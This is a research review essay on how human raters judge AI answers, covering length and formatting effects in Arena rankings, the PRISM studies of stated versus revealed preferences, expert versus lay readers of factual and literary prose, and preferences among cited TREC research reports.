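An adjusted ranking estimates how people would vote if all answers had the same length and layout. In the second round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra had about the same adjusted rating as NVIDIA's own version of the model (1,054 for NVIDIA's and 1,061 for the other). Yet in 65 extra head-to-head contests, people chose NVIDIA's answer 39 times and the other 18 times. The adjusted ratings are the fairer result if NVIDIA's answers won because they were padded, but if they won because they were more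 informative, the adjustment removes part of what made them better.

Adjusting for length can hide a preference for better answers, because longer answers are sometimes better. For example, cutting a sentence about red pigment from an answer about leaves makes it both shorter and less complete, so a regression that includes length but not completeness will count a preference for the full answer as a preference for length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena also found that voters favoured the answer on the left in one kind of comparison, and it has corrected for this since May 2026. That correction doesn't raise the same problem, because being on the left can't make an answer better.

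Several findings suggest that voters are rewarding more than length itself. In the French data, length mattered much more among short answers. A length advantage of one standard deviation corresponds to a 59% chance of winning when answers are shorter than the median, but less than 52% when they are longer. This may be because short answers often leave out something the user needs. But the same pattern could appear if voters use length as a shortcut for judging quality, since an extra hundred words are harder to notice in a long text.

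Formatting also seems to help most where it is useful. Code blocks were associated with more wins on coding tasks and fewer on writing tasks. Bold type was associated with more wins for explanations, summaries and advice, but not for translations. If voters were only rewarding a polished look, formatting would presumably help on every kind of task. The evidence is rough because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks by keyword, and about a third of the prompts didn't fit any category.

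One of Huang and colleagues' chatbots, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is a more direct case. After the first round, it was in last place, with a median answer of 61 tokens. The agent then trained it further, with people's votes as feedback, and the median rose to 508. Even with style control, the chatbot went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's model to 35 behind. If style control removed the whole effect of length, padding alone would not have improved the adjusted rating. So either the longer answers were better or the adjustment was too weak for answers that had been so short. The extra training could also have improved the chatbot in other ways.

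Zilinskas and colleagues, however, found that bold type mattered less in longer conversations. A lead of one standard deviation in bold type raised a response's odds of winning by 16% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3% when they had asked follow-ups. Perhaps voters rely on appearance until they have more to judge by. But voters choose whether to ask follow-ups, so those who do may differ from those who don't in what they ask and how they judge.

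If style control mainly removed a bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven benchmarks and found no sign that they do. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. These differences could all be due to chance, and the comparison covers only 38 models, without GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Such benchmarks also don't measure whether an answer is well explained.

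Arena now says that nothing is wrong with rewarding style, and that the greater danger is a stylish answer that hides errors. In July 2026 it added an optional ranking that gives automatic fact-checks a 25% weight, which addresses errors more directly than style control does. But the fact-check score is the average truth of an answer's claims, so it doesn't show whether a longer answer won because it covered more of the question.

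### An experiment that would separate them

An experimenter could separate the effect of length from that of content by writing four versions of each answer: a few facts in few words, the same facts in many words, more facts in few words, and more facts in many words. Voters would see two of the versions in random positions, with the same formatting. If they prefer the wordier of two versions with the same facts, they are using length as a shortcut for judging quality. If they prefer the version with more facts when the word counts match, they are rewarding content. The added facts would have to help answer the question, because otherwise the test would only show whether people like filler.

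Such an experiment would need far more than the 100 pairs per feature that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. Detecting a 56% win rate reliably takes about 550 votes, and detecting the 53% that Zilinskas and colleagues estimate for bold type takes about 2,900. Arena and Compar:IA could easily collect that many.

Formatting is easier to test, since a voting site can display the same words with or without bold type and headings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. But a win for the formatted version wouldn't prove that voters had judged by appearance. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. An experimenter would therefore also need to test how well readers understand each version and how quickly they find what they need. If the formatted version wins votes but does no better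 on either measure, the formatting has improved only the answer's appearance.

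## Do people reward the qualities they say they want?

Participants in the PRISM study first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities of an AI model's answers were to them. Of the seven qualities they later judged in real answers, helpfulness had the highest average (90), followed by factuality (89), good writing (87), safety (81), coverage of different viewpoints (76), creativity (70) and fit with their own values (54). The survey did not mention length or formatting. The same people then rated answers to their own prompts, so their stated preferences can be compared with the preferences their ratings imply.

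Chen and colleagues made this comparison for 1,396 participants, who had rated responses from 21 models. They used a regression to estimate how many points higher or lower a response is rated when it is one standard deviation above another response to the same prompt on a given feature. The regression holds constant the other features, the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen.

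| Feature | How a program measured it | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | 5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of three gross faults | 1.58 |
| Caution | Phrases about risk or seeking professional help | 0.05 |
| Density of information | Names and numbers per 100 words | −0.51 |
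| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot answer" | −2.14 |

Length has the largest weight, as it did in Arena's regression. Yet in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. Length still mattered later in the conversations, when participants rated two responses from the same model, but its weight fell to 1.84.

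These effects are small compared with the 52-point gap between a typical participant's best and worst responses. The model and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding all twelve features that Chen and colleagues measured raised this to only 25.6%.

The measure of coherence is also very crude. It counts responses that break off mid-sentence, invent the user's next message or repeat themselves heavily. A length cap cut off about 13% of responses mid-sentence. Both the orderly and the jumbled leaf answers would get a perfect score, so the figure of 1.58 is almost no evidence of how much people value good order.

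The weights are correlational, and they may be quite different for a report of several pages, since the responses date from 2023 and have a median length of 57 words. In the French votes, for example, length mattered much less in long answers.

### Why longer answers seemed more factual

After each conversation, participants rated their favourite first response on the same seven qualities. They tended to rate it as more "factual and informative" when it was longer relative to its rivals (standardised association 0.09). Its density of names and numbers relative to its rivals had almost no association with this rating (0.01). When length and density were measured for the favourite alone, the associations were 0.16 and 0.00.

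The survey item combines two qualities, and longer answers are often more informative, so higher ratings for longer answers don't necessarily mean that people mistake length for truth. The density measure doesn't capture the added information, because an answer that doubles in length and contains twice as many names and numbers has the same density. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, so their data can't show whether accuracy itself raised the ratings.

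Votes on Arena give better evidence about accuracy. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 115,396 votes from 2024 and 2025 on answers averaging 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words. They used a language model, GLM 5.2, to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy affected votes more than any other feature, which fits the importance that PRISM participants gave it. Most of the effect came from bad answers. When two answers are otherwise alike, an average voter picks one that scores 7 over one that scores 3 in 73% of cases, but picks a 10 over a 7 in only 57%. By comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time.

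This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that voters punish severe errors and overlook small ones. It also suggests that the tiny weight on factuality in LFQA-HP-1M understates how much people care about accuracy. However, GLM 5.2 also gave low scores to code that would not run and to answers that missed a factual question, so its "accuracy" covers more than the share of true claims.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

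People may still differ in what they care about. If one participant puts factuality above everything else and another puts creativity first, the first should reward factual answers more. To test this, Chen and colleagues used each participant's *relative* priorities, because someone who rates everything at 90 has not said what matters most. They then measured each attribute in three ways. For factuality, these were:

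- **A text proxy:** the density of names and numbers in the response.
- **A fitted combination:** a weighted sum of all twelve text features, with the weights chosen to predict how factual participants found their favourite responses.
- **Other people's perceptions:** the average factuality rating that other participants had given to the model that wrote the response.

The researchers derived the second and third measures from half the participants and applied them to the other half, so nobody's own perceptions contributed to the test of their priorities.

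With text proxies, stated priorities made almost no difference. When a participant ranked an attribute one standard deviation higher as a priority, its weight in their ratings rose by an average of 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. The increase was 0.42 points with the fitted combinations and 0.93 with other people's perceptions, so people who said they cared about an attribute tended to prefer models that others found strong on it.

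When Chen and colleagues deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes, the average effect disappeared (−0.06). This suggests that the result doesn't just reflect some people being more sensitive to general quality, which was a possible explanation because a model that seems helpful usually seems factual too. With all three measures in one regression, the match between priorities and other people's perceptions was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43), and close to zero for values (0.17). The low figure for values is unsurprising, because people rated models against their own values, and it is hard to learn from those ratings whether a model reflects someone else's.

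Other people's perceptions may work best partly because averaging many ratings removes noise. The fitted combinations predicted new participants' perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12, and chance could explain the difference between their result and the one for other people's perceptions. The third measure also reflects a model's general reputation and can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Still, the near-zero result for text proxies is probably due more to the proxies than to any lack of self-knowledge. Even the strongest average effect is under one rating point, so knowing someone's priorities is little help in predicting how they will rate a particular answer.

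### Requests about length

Participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback on each conversation. Chen and colleagues used text rules to search this feedback for requests about length. They detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. About three-quarters of the requests flagged by the rules were correct, but the rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified.

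These requests predicted ratings in other conversations. A participant who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would have a length weight about 6.2 points lower than one who never made a request about length, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. This is an extrapolation, because almost nobody asked that consistently. The association was weaker (3.5 points) but still clear with only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining ratings they had already given.

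Requests had no detectable association with the length weight in the same conversation, possibly because people complain about length after seeing long answers, including ones they liked for other reasons.

Relative priorities from the survey did not detectably improve predictions of the length weight. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to ask people about concrete features, which seems sensible, but the comparison is a little unfair because the survey covered abstract qualities and not length. We don't know whether a slider for length would have worked as well as the written requests.

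### How much people differ

Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. The weight on length averaged 0.23 in units of each person's own spread of ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. Fradkin and colleagues, who also assume a bell curve, estimate that 9% of Arena voters do too, even though Arena's answers are about ten times as long.

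Tastes in formatting vary more. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that adding a table makes the average voter slightly more likely to pick an answer (54% of the time), but that 42% of voters would prefer the answer without one. Emojis divide voters more evenly, with 46% preferring answers without them.

The same person's taste also changes. In PRISM, the weight given to length varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. Fradkin and colleagues can't separate the two because they treat every vote as if it came from a different voter. Their percentages may therefore describe votes better than they describe people, because someone who dislikes a table in one answer may want one in the next.

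Noise can make people's preferences look more different than they are. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. On average, a user's ranking had a correlation with the overall ranking of only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 under Elo, a rating system from chess. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking fails most users. But the typical user had judged a few dozen pairs drawn from 20 models, or only a handful of answers per model. Rankings based on so few votes would disagree with the overall one even if everybody had identical tastes. The correlation is also hard to trust because it changes so much when a different formula is applied to the same votes.

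### Does it help to know the person?

Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information helps to predict how someone will rank responses in a new conversation. A regression that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. These were the changes, in percentage points, when the researchers added information about the person or improved the shared model:

| Change to the prediction | Effect on accuracy |
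|---|---|
| Add requests and comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's past taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible model that still treats everyone alike | +1.11 |

Only the first of the two small gains is distinguishable from zero, and it might not survive a correction for the dozen comparisons the researchers made. A better model of shared taste helped about eight times as much. Individual tastes could still matter, since participants had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate anyone's weights well. Estimates from two random halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02, and simulations by Chen and colleagues produced similarly low correlations even when the differences between people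 were real.

People's inconsistency limits how accurately their preferences can be predicted. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied how chatbots should use stored personal details, had ten people judge the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a person picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, two independent choices will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and even the best possible predictor would be right at most about 80% of the time. The sample is small and the task is different, but the result suggests that 65.8% is closer to the limit than it looks.

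A longer history of each person's choices might help predict their preferences. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers filled in a survey about their tastes and then chose between two 150-word literary passages in each of 100 pairs. Three readers judged each pair and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted the other ten with a reported accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 67.7% for a model that predicted the majority's choices.

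The 75.8% is probably too high. Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the best result, which will often be lucky on a test of only ten pairs. A simpler method without this step predicted about 62% of a reader's choices. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well (61%) when given only the reader's survey answers and demographics, although its predictions may have reflected tastes that most readers share.

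Fradkin and colleagues are more optimistic about personal information. In their simulation, a system chooses among answers from ten models. If it picks the best answer for the average voter, it beats the strongest single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of the time. If it also has the user's tastes, it wins 65% of the time, or 60% if it learns them from 40 past choices. But the simulated users have fixed tastes, and no real person voted on the system's choices. The real gain would probably be smaller, since length preferences shifted so much between conversations in PRISM.

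In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation on real people. In September 2025 they brought back 530 PRISM participants. Of these, 92% agreed that the description they had written in 2023 still reflected what they wanted from an AI. Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which: an unmodified Llama model, a version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, a version also adapted to that participant's own ratings, and one with a description of the participant in its instructions.

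Training on everyone's ratings raised the average score by 4.3 points out of 100 over the unmodified model. Adapting to the individual raised it by 5.8, so about three quarters of the benefit came from shared taste. The version given a description of the participant in its instructions scored 3.6 points below the unmodified model. Some descriptions contained only demographics, while others also summarized the participant's stated preferences and past ratings. This version also gave the shortest answers, and once the researchers adjusted for length, participants were no longer detectably less likely to choose it.

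The two trained versions had also become more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, according to scores from GPT-5.4. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after adjustment for length. Specific, concrete content was more strongly associated with ratings than either trait was. PRISM's survey had no question about whether people wanted to be flattered.

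## Do experts and ordinary readers reward the same qualities?

Experts notice mistakes and gaps that ordinary readers miss, so the two groups may choose different answers even when they want the same things. They may also have different tastes. Knowledge seems to explain much of the difference for factual answers, while taste matters more for literary prose.

### Factual answers

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. They picked the better answer in each pair and wrote a paragraph explaining why, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question. In 75 pairs, GPT-3, an early language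 model, had written one answer and a Reddit user the other. Reddit users had written both answers in the other 65.

The researchers then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written about answers from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that consulted web pages. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 for crowdworkers, a gap that could be due to chance in samples this small. Crowdworkers were more likely to choose an answer for being concise or for giving specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and equally common in each.

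The experts' comments show how knowledge helps them spot errors and omissions. One rejected an answer because it said that blood thinners break up clots, which they don't. Another compared two explanations of baldness and preferred the one that covered hormones and the environment over the one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both had left out genetics. A reader who didn't already know about the genetic cause could hardly have noticed that omission.

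The comparison of 36 with 20 is rough because the two groups judged different questions and different models' answers. The experts' explanations were also about three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality. The crowdworkers had the source documents in front of them and mostly checked whether those supported the answer. Their preference for short answers is also surprising, since longer answers tend to win on Arena. It may be specific to WebGPT's answers, or to the reasons people give when asked.

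Wu and Aji ran a cleaner test in *Style Over Substance* (2023) by deliberately adding flaws to answers. Their raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Factual errors are harder for a fluent reader to spot than grammatical mistakes, because the reader must already know the fact or look it up.

Experts don't always agree with one another either. In the four fields where Xu and colleagues had more than one expert, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Agreement was higher when both answers came from people than when one came from GPT-3. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to experts weighing the same qualities differently, not to careless judging.

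Agreement can be lower still for long reports. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had four computer scientists and a mathematician rank research reports written by AI systems. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports, yet agreed only 55% of the time. Agreement was higher in three similar projects that Hwang and colleagues reviewed, at 68%, 68% and 84%.

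### Literary prose

The largest gap between trained and general readers appears in a study of fiction and literary nonfiction, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). In it, 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programs, imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which contained twenty excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

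The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In some comparisons, judges chose the better-written passage, while in others they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI passage in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds of choosing it are 75 to 25, or 3, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 25 to 75, or one third. Dividing 3 by one third gives an odds ratio of 9. The ratio is above 1 when readers choose the AI passage more often and below 1 when they choose the human one more often.

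An odds ratio of this kind is easy to misread because it is the square of the ordinary odds. Trained readers had an odds ratio of 0.13 on writing quality, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, which means these readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time (0.36 / 1.36). They preferred human writing by a little under three to one, still a strong preference. The percentages in the table come from the same calculation and match the study's own percentages where it gives them.

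| Passages and question | Readers | Odds ratio | Chose the AI passage | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted models, quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted models, style | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted models, style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
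| Fine-tuned models, quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned models, style | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned models, style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

With prompted models, trained readers clearly preferred the human passages, while general readers leaned towards the AI ones. Trained readers also agreed with each other more often. Two trained readers made the same choice on about 77% of pairs (kappa = 0.41), compared with about 55% for two general readers (kappa = 0.08), which is barely above the 50% expected from random choices.

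### What the two groups said they liked

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the explanations that the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges had to give for their choices. Lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed well, seemed organised or were easy to follow, and called writing "moving" or "beautiful" without saying what made it so. The writers gave longer explanations (an average of 126 words, compared with 79) and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

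Writers and lay judges sometimes noticed the same feature but disagreed about its value. In one pair of passages, a writer admired one for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, while a lay judge had to reread it and chose the other for its simple language. Another lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences.

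These explanations partly echo the instructions. The question about quality listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider, so it isn't surprising that many readers mentioned flow. But both groups saw the same wording, so it can't easily explain why the writers also discussed voice and imagery. The writers may also care more about readability than their explanations suggest. After learning that a passage they had preferred was AI-generated, one writer admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability".

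Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for similar differences without relying on readers' stated reasons. They used five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, measured 17 features of each story, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. Then they grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in each reader's model. One group contained mostly lay readers, whose choices depended on sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability. The other contained mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotional tone. Literature students were spread across both groups.

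The datasets differed in both their readers and their stories. Business students judged film synopses by a small model and by average writers, while critics and writers judged stories from *The New Yorker* against stories by GPT-4 and other models. A feature can help predict preferences only if it varies among the stories a person reads, so the two groups may partly reflect differences between the stories. To separate readers' tastes from the effects of the stories, Marco and colleagues would need lay readers and critics to judge the same texts, as Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers did.

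### What changed after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty and colleagues next fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the models to write the excerpts from their descriptions. They left the original passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data.

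When judging quality, trained readers now chose the AI passage 58% of the time, up from 27%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%, so their preference for AI was modest but probably real. General readers chose it 70% of the time, so both groups now favored the AI passages, though general readers did so more often.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the fine-tuned passages no longer sounded like a chatbot. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained readers were much less likely to choose one with a high detector score, while the score barely affected general readers' choices. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detector scores and trained readers' choices, so most of what put them off was something other than clichés.

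GPT-4o corrected the grammar and anything awkward or illogical in the fine-tuned models' output before readers saw it, so some of the improvement may come from copy-editing rather than fine-tuning. There was also only one fine-tuned passage per author, which was compared with three human ones, so the result for quality among trained readers is based on 30 AI passages.

Larger and longer comparisons from 2026 don't settle whether ordinary readers prefer AI prose. In a blind *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. That is close to the 57% for prompted models, but people who choose to take a newspaper quiz about AI writing may not be typical readers.

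Avid readers of translated novels tended to prefer human translations to AI ones. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 people who read at least a dozen books a year. Each read the opening of two novels, about 8,000 words, in a published human translation and in one made by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They preferred the human version of the whole excerpt in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When they compared the same translations in sections of about 300 words, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%), which is unlikely to be chance.

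These readers had no special training, and their reasons resembled those of the lay judges. In 15 of the 19 comparisons where they preferred the human version overall, they mentioned how smoothly it read. A preference for smooth prose can therefore hurt AI text as well as help it. The AI translations were uneven, with weak patches that someone reading a single short passage might not see. Translation differs from imitation, though, in that a translator works from a finished novel.

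Readers also agreed less about whole excerpts than about short sections. Two people read each book, and they preferred the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of 15 books. On the short sections they agreed 64% of the time, and 80% of the time when both thought one version was much better. Ferstler and colleagues suggest that readers largely agree about which passages are good or bad, but differ in how much the bad passages lower their opinion of the whole. If so, a single overall vote on a long text misses much of the agreement about its parts.

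### What low agreement means for training

Developers who train a reward model on general readers' votes face a kappa like 0.08, and what they should do about it depends on the cause. If readers share the same tastes but choose inconsistently, more votes will solve the problem. The reliability of an average of *n* readers is roughly

*n*κ / (1 + (*n* − 1)κ)

where κ is the kappa and a reliability of 1 means that a new group of readers would produce the same averages. Chakrabarty and colleagues had three trained readers and 19 general readers judge each pair of prompted passages. With kappas of 0.41 and 0.08, that gives 0.68 for the trained readers and 0.62 for the general ones. Nineteen general readers are thus almost as good a guide to general readers' average taste as three trained readers are to the average taste of trained readers.

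When raters disagree because their tastes differ, more votes only make the average more precise. Suppose half of readers want a 100-word answer and half want 500 words. A 300-word answer may get the best average rating, because it mildly annoys everyone, while a 100-word or 500-word answer badly annoys half the readers. A policy trained on those ratings would learn to write 300-word answers, even though no reader prefers that length.

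Training can also exaggerate a small majority. When 57% of readers prefer one style, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of only 0.3 points. But a policy that only maximises the reward will use that style every time, even for the 43% who prefer the other.

A low kappa doesn't show why readers disagree. Carelessness probably isn't the main cause here, because Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. Even careful readers are somewhat inconsistent. In the study of chatbots and stored personal details, people who judged the same pairs twice chose the same answer 68% of the time. If general readers of fiction were equally consistent and all had the same tastes, two of them should agree about 68% of the time. They agreed about 55% of the time, which suggests that taste accounts for some of the difference.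 Asking the same readers to judge the same passages again would give a much better estimate.

Low agreement matters less when comparing whole systems, because each system's score combines many votes and individual quirks tend to cancel out. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using overall preferences to rank systems, but not to judge single reports or single qualities. A reward model's task is harder because it must score one text at a time.

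### Whose judgments should count?

The argument for expert labels is strongest where raters can be mistaken. Someone who prefers a well-written medical answer and then learns that it gives the wrong dose will usually change their mind, so the original vote was a poor record of what they wanted. Adding more lay raters won't help if they all miss the same error. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, for example, missed most of the factual errors in assertively worded answers.

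Higher agreement is also an argument for using experts, though a weaker one, because each label carries more information. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, warns that a uniform group of experts may agree because its members share the same biases. That could easily apply to 28 young writers from a few American graduate programs. According to the review, training also makes raters more consistent. This is clearly an improvement when they learn to spot factual errors, but when they learn to prefer a certain kind of prose, they may agree more only because they have adopted the trainer's taste.

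For prose, the intended readers' judgment should count for more than the experts'. A reader who enjoys a plain passage more than an experimental one hasn't made an error that an expert could correct. Experts may also be poor judges of whether a beginner can follow an explanation, since they already know what it means. That matters for questions like those Xu and colleagues used, where the person asking wants a simple account.

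Trained readers' judgments may still be useful for prose that isn't meant for them. Readers in these experiments saw a few short passages, while someone who uses a chatbot every day sees the same phrases hundreds of times. A cliché that is harmless once may become irritating with repetition, and people who read a lot may notice it sooner. An experiment could test this by having general readers judge the same model's prose over several weeks. If their choices moved towards those of the trained readers, their early choices would be a bad guide to their later preferences.

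Developers could have experts mark errors and omissions, and ask the intended readers which answer they found clearer or more enjoyable. This fits the advice of Xu and colleagues to have evaluators judge qualities such as factuality and completeness separately. It would cost more, though. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $7.50 per quality judgment, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Experts may also need more than a degree in the right field, because Hwang and colleagues found that experts' assessments also depended on how well they knew the specific topic of the question.

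## What do people prefer in a cited research report?

Many AI systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and writing a report that cites them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Readers comparing two such reports may care about how much each covers, how easily it reads and how well sourced it looks. In one round of a 2026 competition, assessors preferred the reports that covered slightly fewer of the required points.

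### The TREC 2026 comparisons

The competition was part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test their systems on shared tasks. Each system wrote reports of up to 1,024 words on 119 questions, using a collection of more than 550 million documents. For some of the questions, assessors working for NIST, the US standards agency, compared reports side by side, and the Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into ratings. The organisers' latest overview, the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), covers the 2025 track. They don't appear to have published one for 2026 yet, so the 2026 results below come from teams that took part.

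*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that a team from RMIT University in Melbourne entered in the human comparisons. One ran on GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights, and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Assessors judged the reports in two batches, on different questions. For each question, people also listed the points a good report should include, and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked which points each report fully covered.

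| | GLM-5 system | GPT-5.6 system |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 (17 topics): preference rating | 1212.8 | 1062.7 |
| Batch 1: listed points covered | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Batch 2 (25 topics): preference rating | 1049.0 | 1124.7 |
| Batch 2: listed points covered | 60.5% | 70.2% |

If these ratings use the same scale as Arena's, the 150-point gap in the first batch means assessors would choose the GLM-5 report about 70% of the time. They favoured it on 13 of the 17 topics, and a difference this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.006). The GPT-5.6 system led in the second batch, but the margin could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

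The first batch doesn't show that people dislike complete reports. The two systems' coverage differed by less than seven percentage points, so the GLM-5 reports needed only a small advantage in something else to be preferred. On some topics, they did better despite covering much less. For a question about school safety, the GLM-5 report covered a third of the listed points and won 13 of its 14 comparisons. The GPT-5.6 report covered five sixths of the points, won six comparisons, lost six and tied two.

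A third system, whose reports were little more than collections of facts, was rated poorly. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracted claims from the documents, turned each into a sentence and printed the sentences in the order it had selected them. The reports averaged 996 words, close to the limit, and the paper acknowledges that this method can produce a list of facts with weak transitions. The system's ratings were 975 and 940, so assessors would have chosen the GLM-5 report over its report about 80% of the time in the first batch. But it also covered only 59% of the listed points in that batch, compared with 73% for the median system, so its poor ratings could be due to missing content as well as poor order.

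Coverage does predict preferences fairly well in another set of research reports. For *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected people's blind choices within 80 pairs of reports from commercial and open-source research systems, then tested how well GPT-5.5 could predict them using different criteria. When it scored each report almost entirely on whether it met the requirements of the task and supported its claims, it predicted 62 of the 80 choices. When it mainly compared the two reports' reasoning, synthesis and readability, it predicted 66, and with both sets of criteria it predicted 69. Differences of a few pairs could easily be chance, and the second method reused some findings from the first. Checking the requirements probably predicts most choices because reports that cover the task well also tend to be better in other ways.

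### Were the preferred reports easier to read?

Zendel and colleagues suspected that the GPT-5.6 reports were hard work for the assessors. To test this, they used the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a formula that researchers derived in 1975 for US Navy personnel:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is supposed to match a year of American schooling, so 12 is the end of high school and 16 the end of a four-year degree. In the first batch, the GLM-5 reports averaged grade 15.7, with 21.8 words per sentence. The GPT-5.6 reports averaged 34.9 words per sentence and grade 22.2, which is beyond any real school year.

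Most of the 6.5-grade gap comes from sentence length, which contributes 0.39 × (34.9 − 21.8) = 5.1 grades. The remaining 1.4 grades must come from longer words. Since 1.4 / 11.8 is about 0.12, the GPT-5.6 reports had roughly one extra syllable for every eight words.

Punctuation alone can produce a gap of five grades. The first two sentences of the orderly leaf answer have 14 and 13 words. Joining them with a semicolon would double the average sentence length to 27 words and raise the grade by 5.3, though hardly anyone would find them harder to follow. A thousand words of 35-word sentences probably is tiring, but the formula can't distinguish a clear long sentence from a tangled one. If a program misses the breaks between list items, it may also count the whole list as one sentence.

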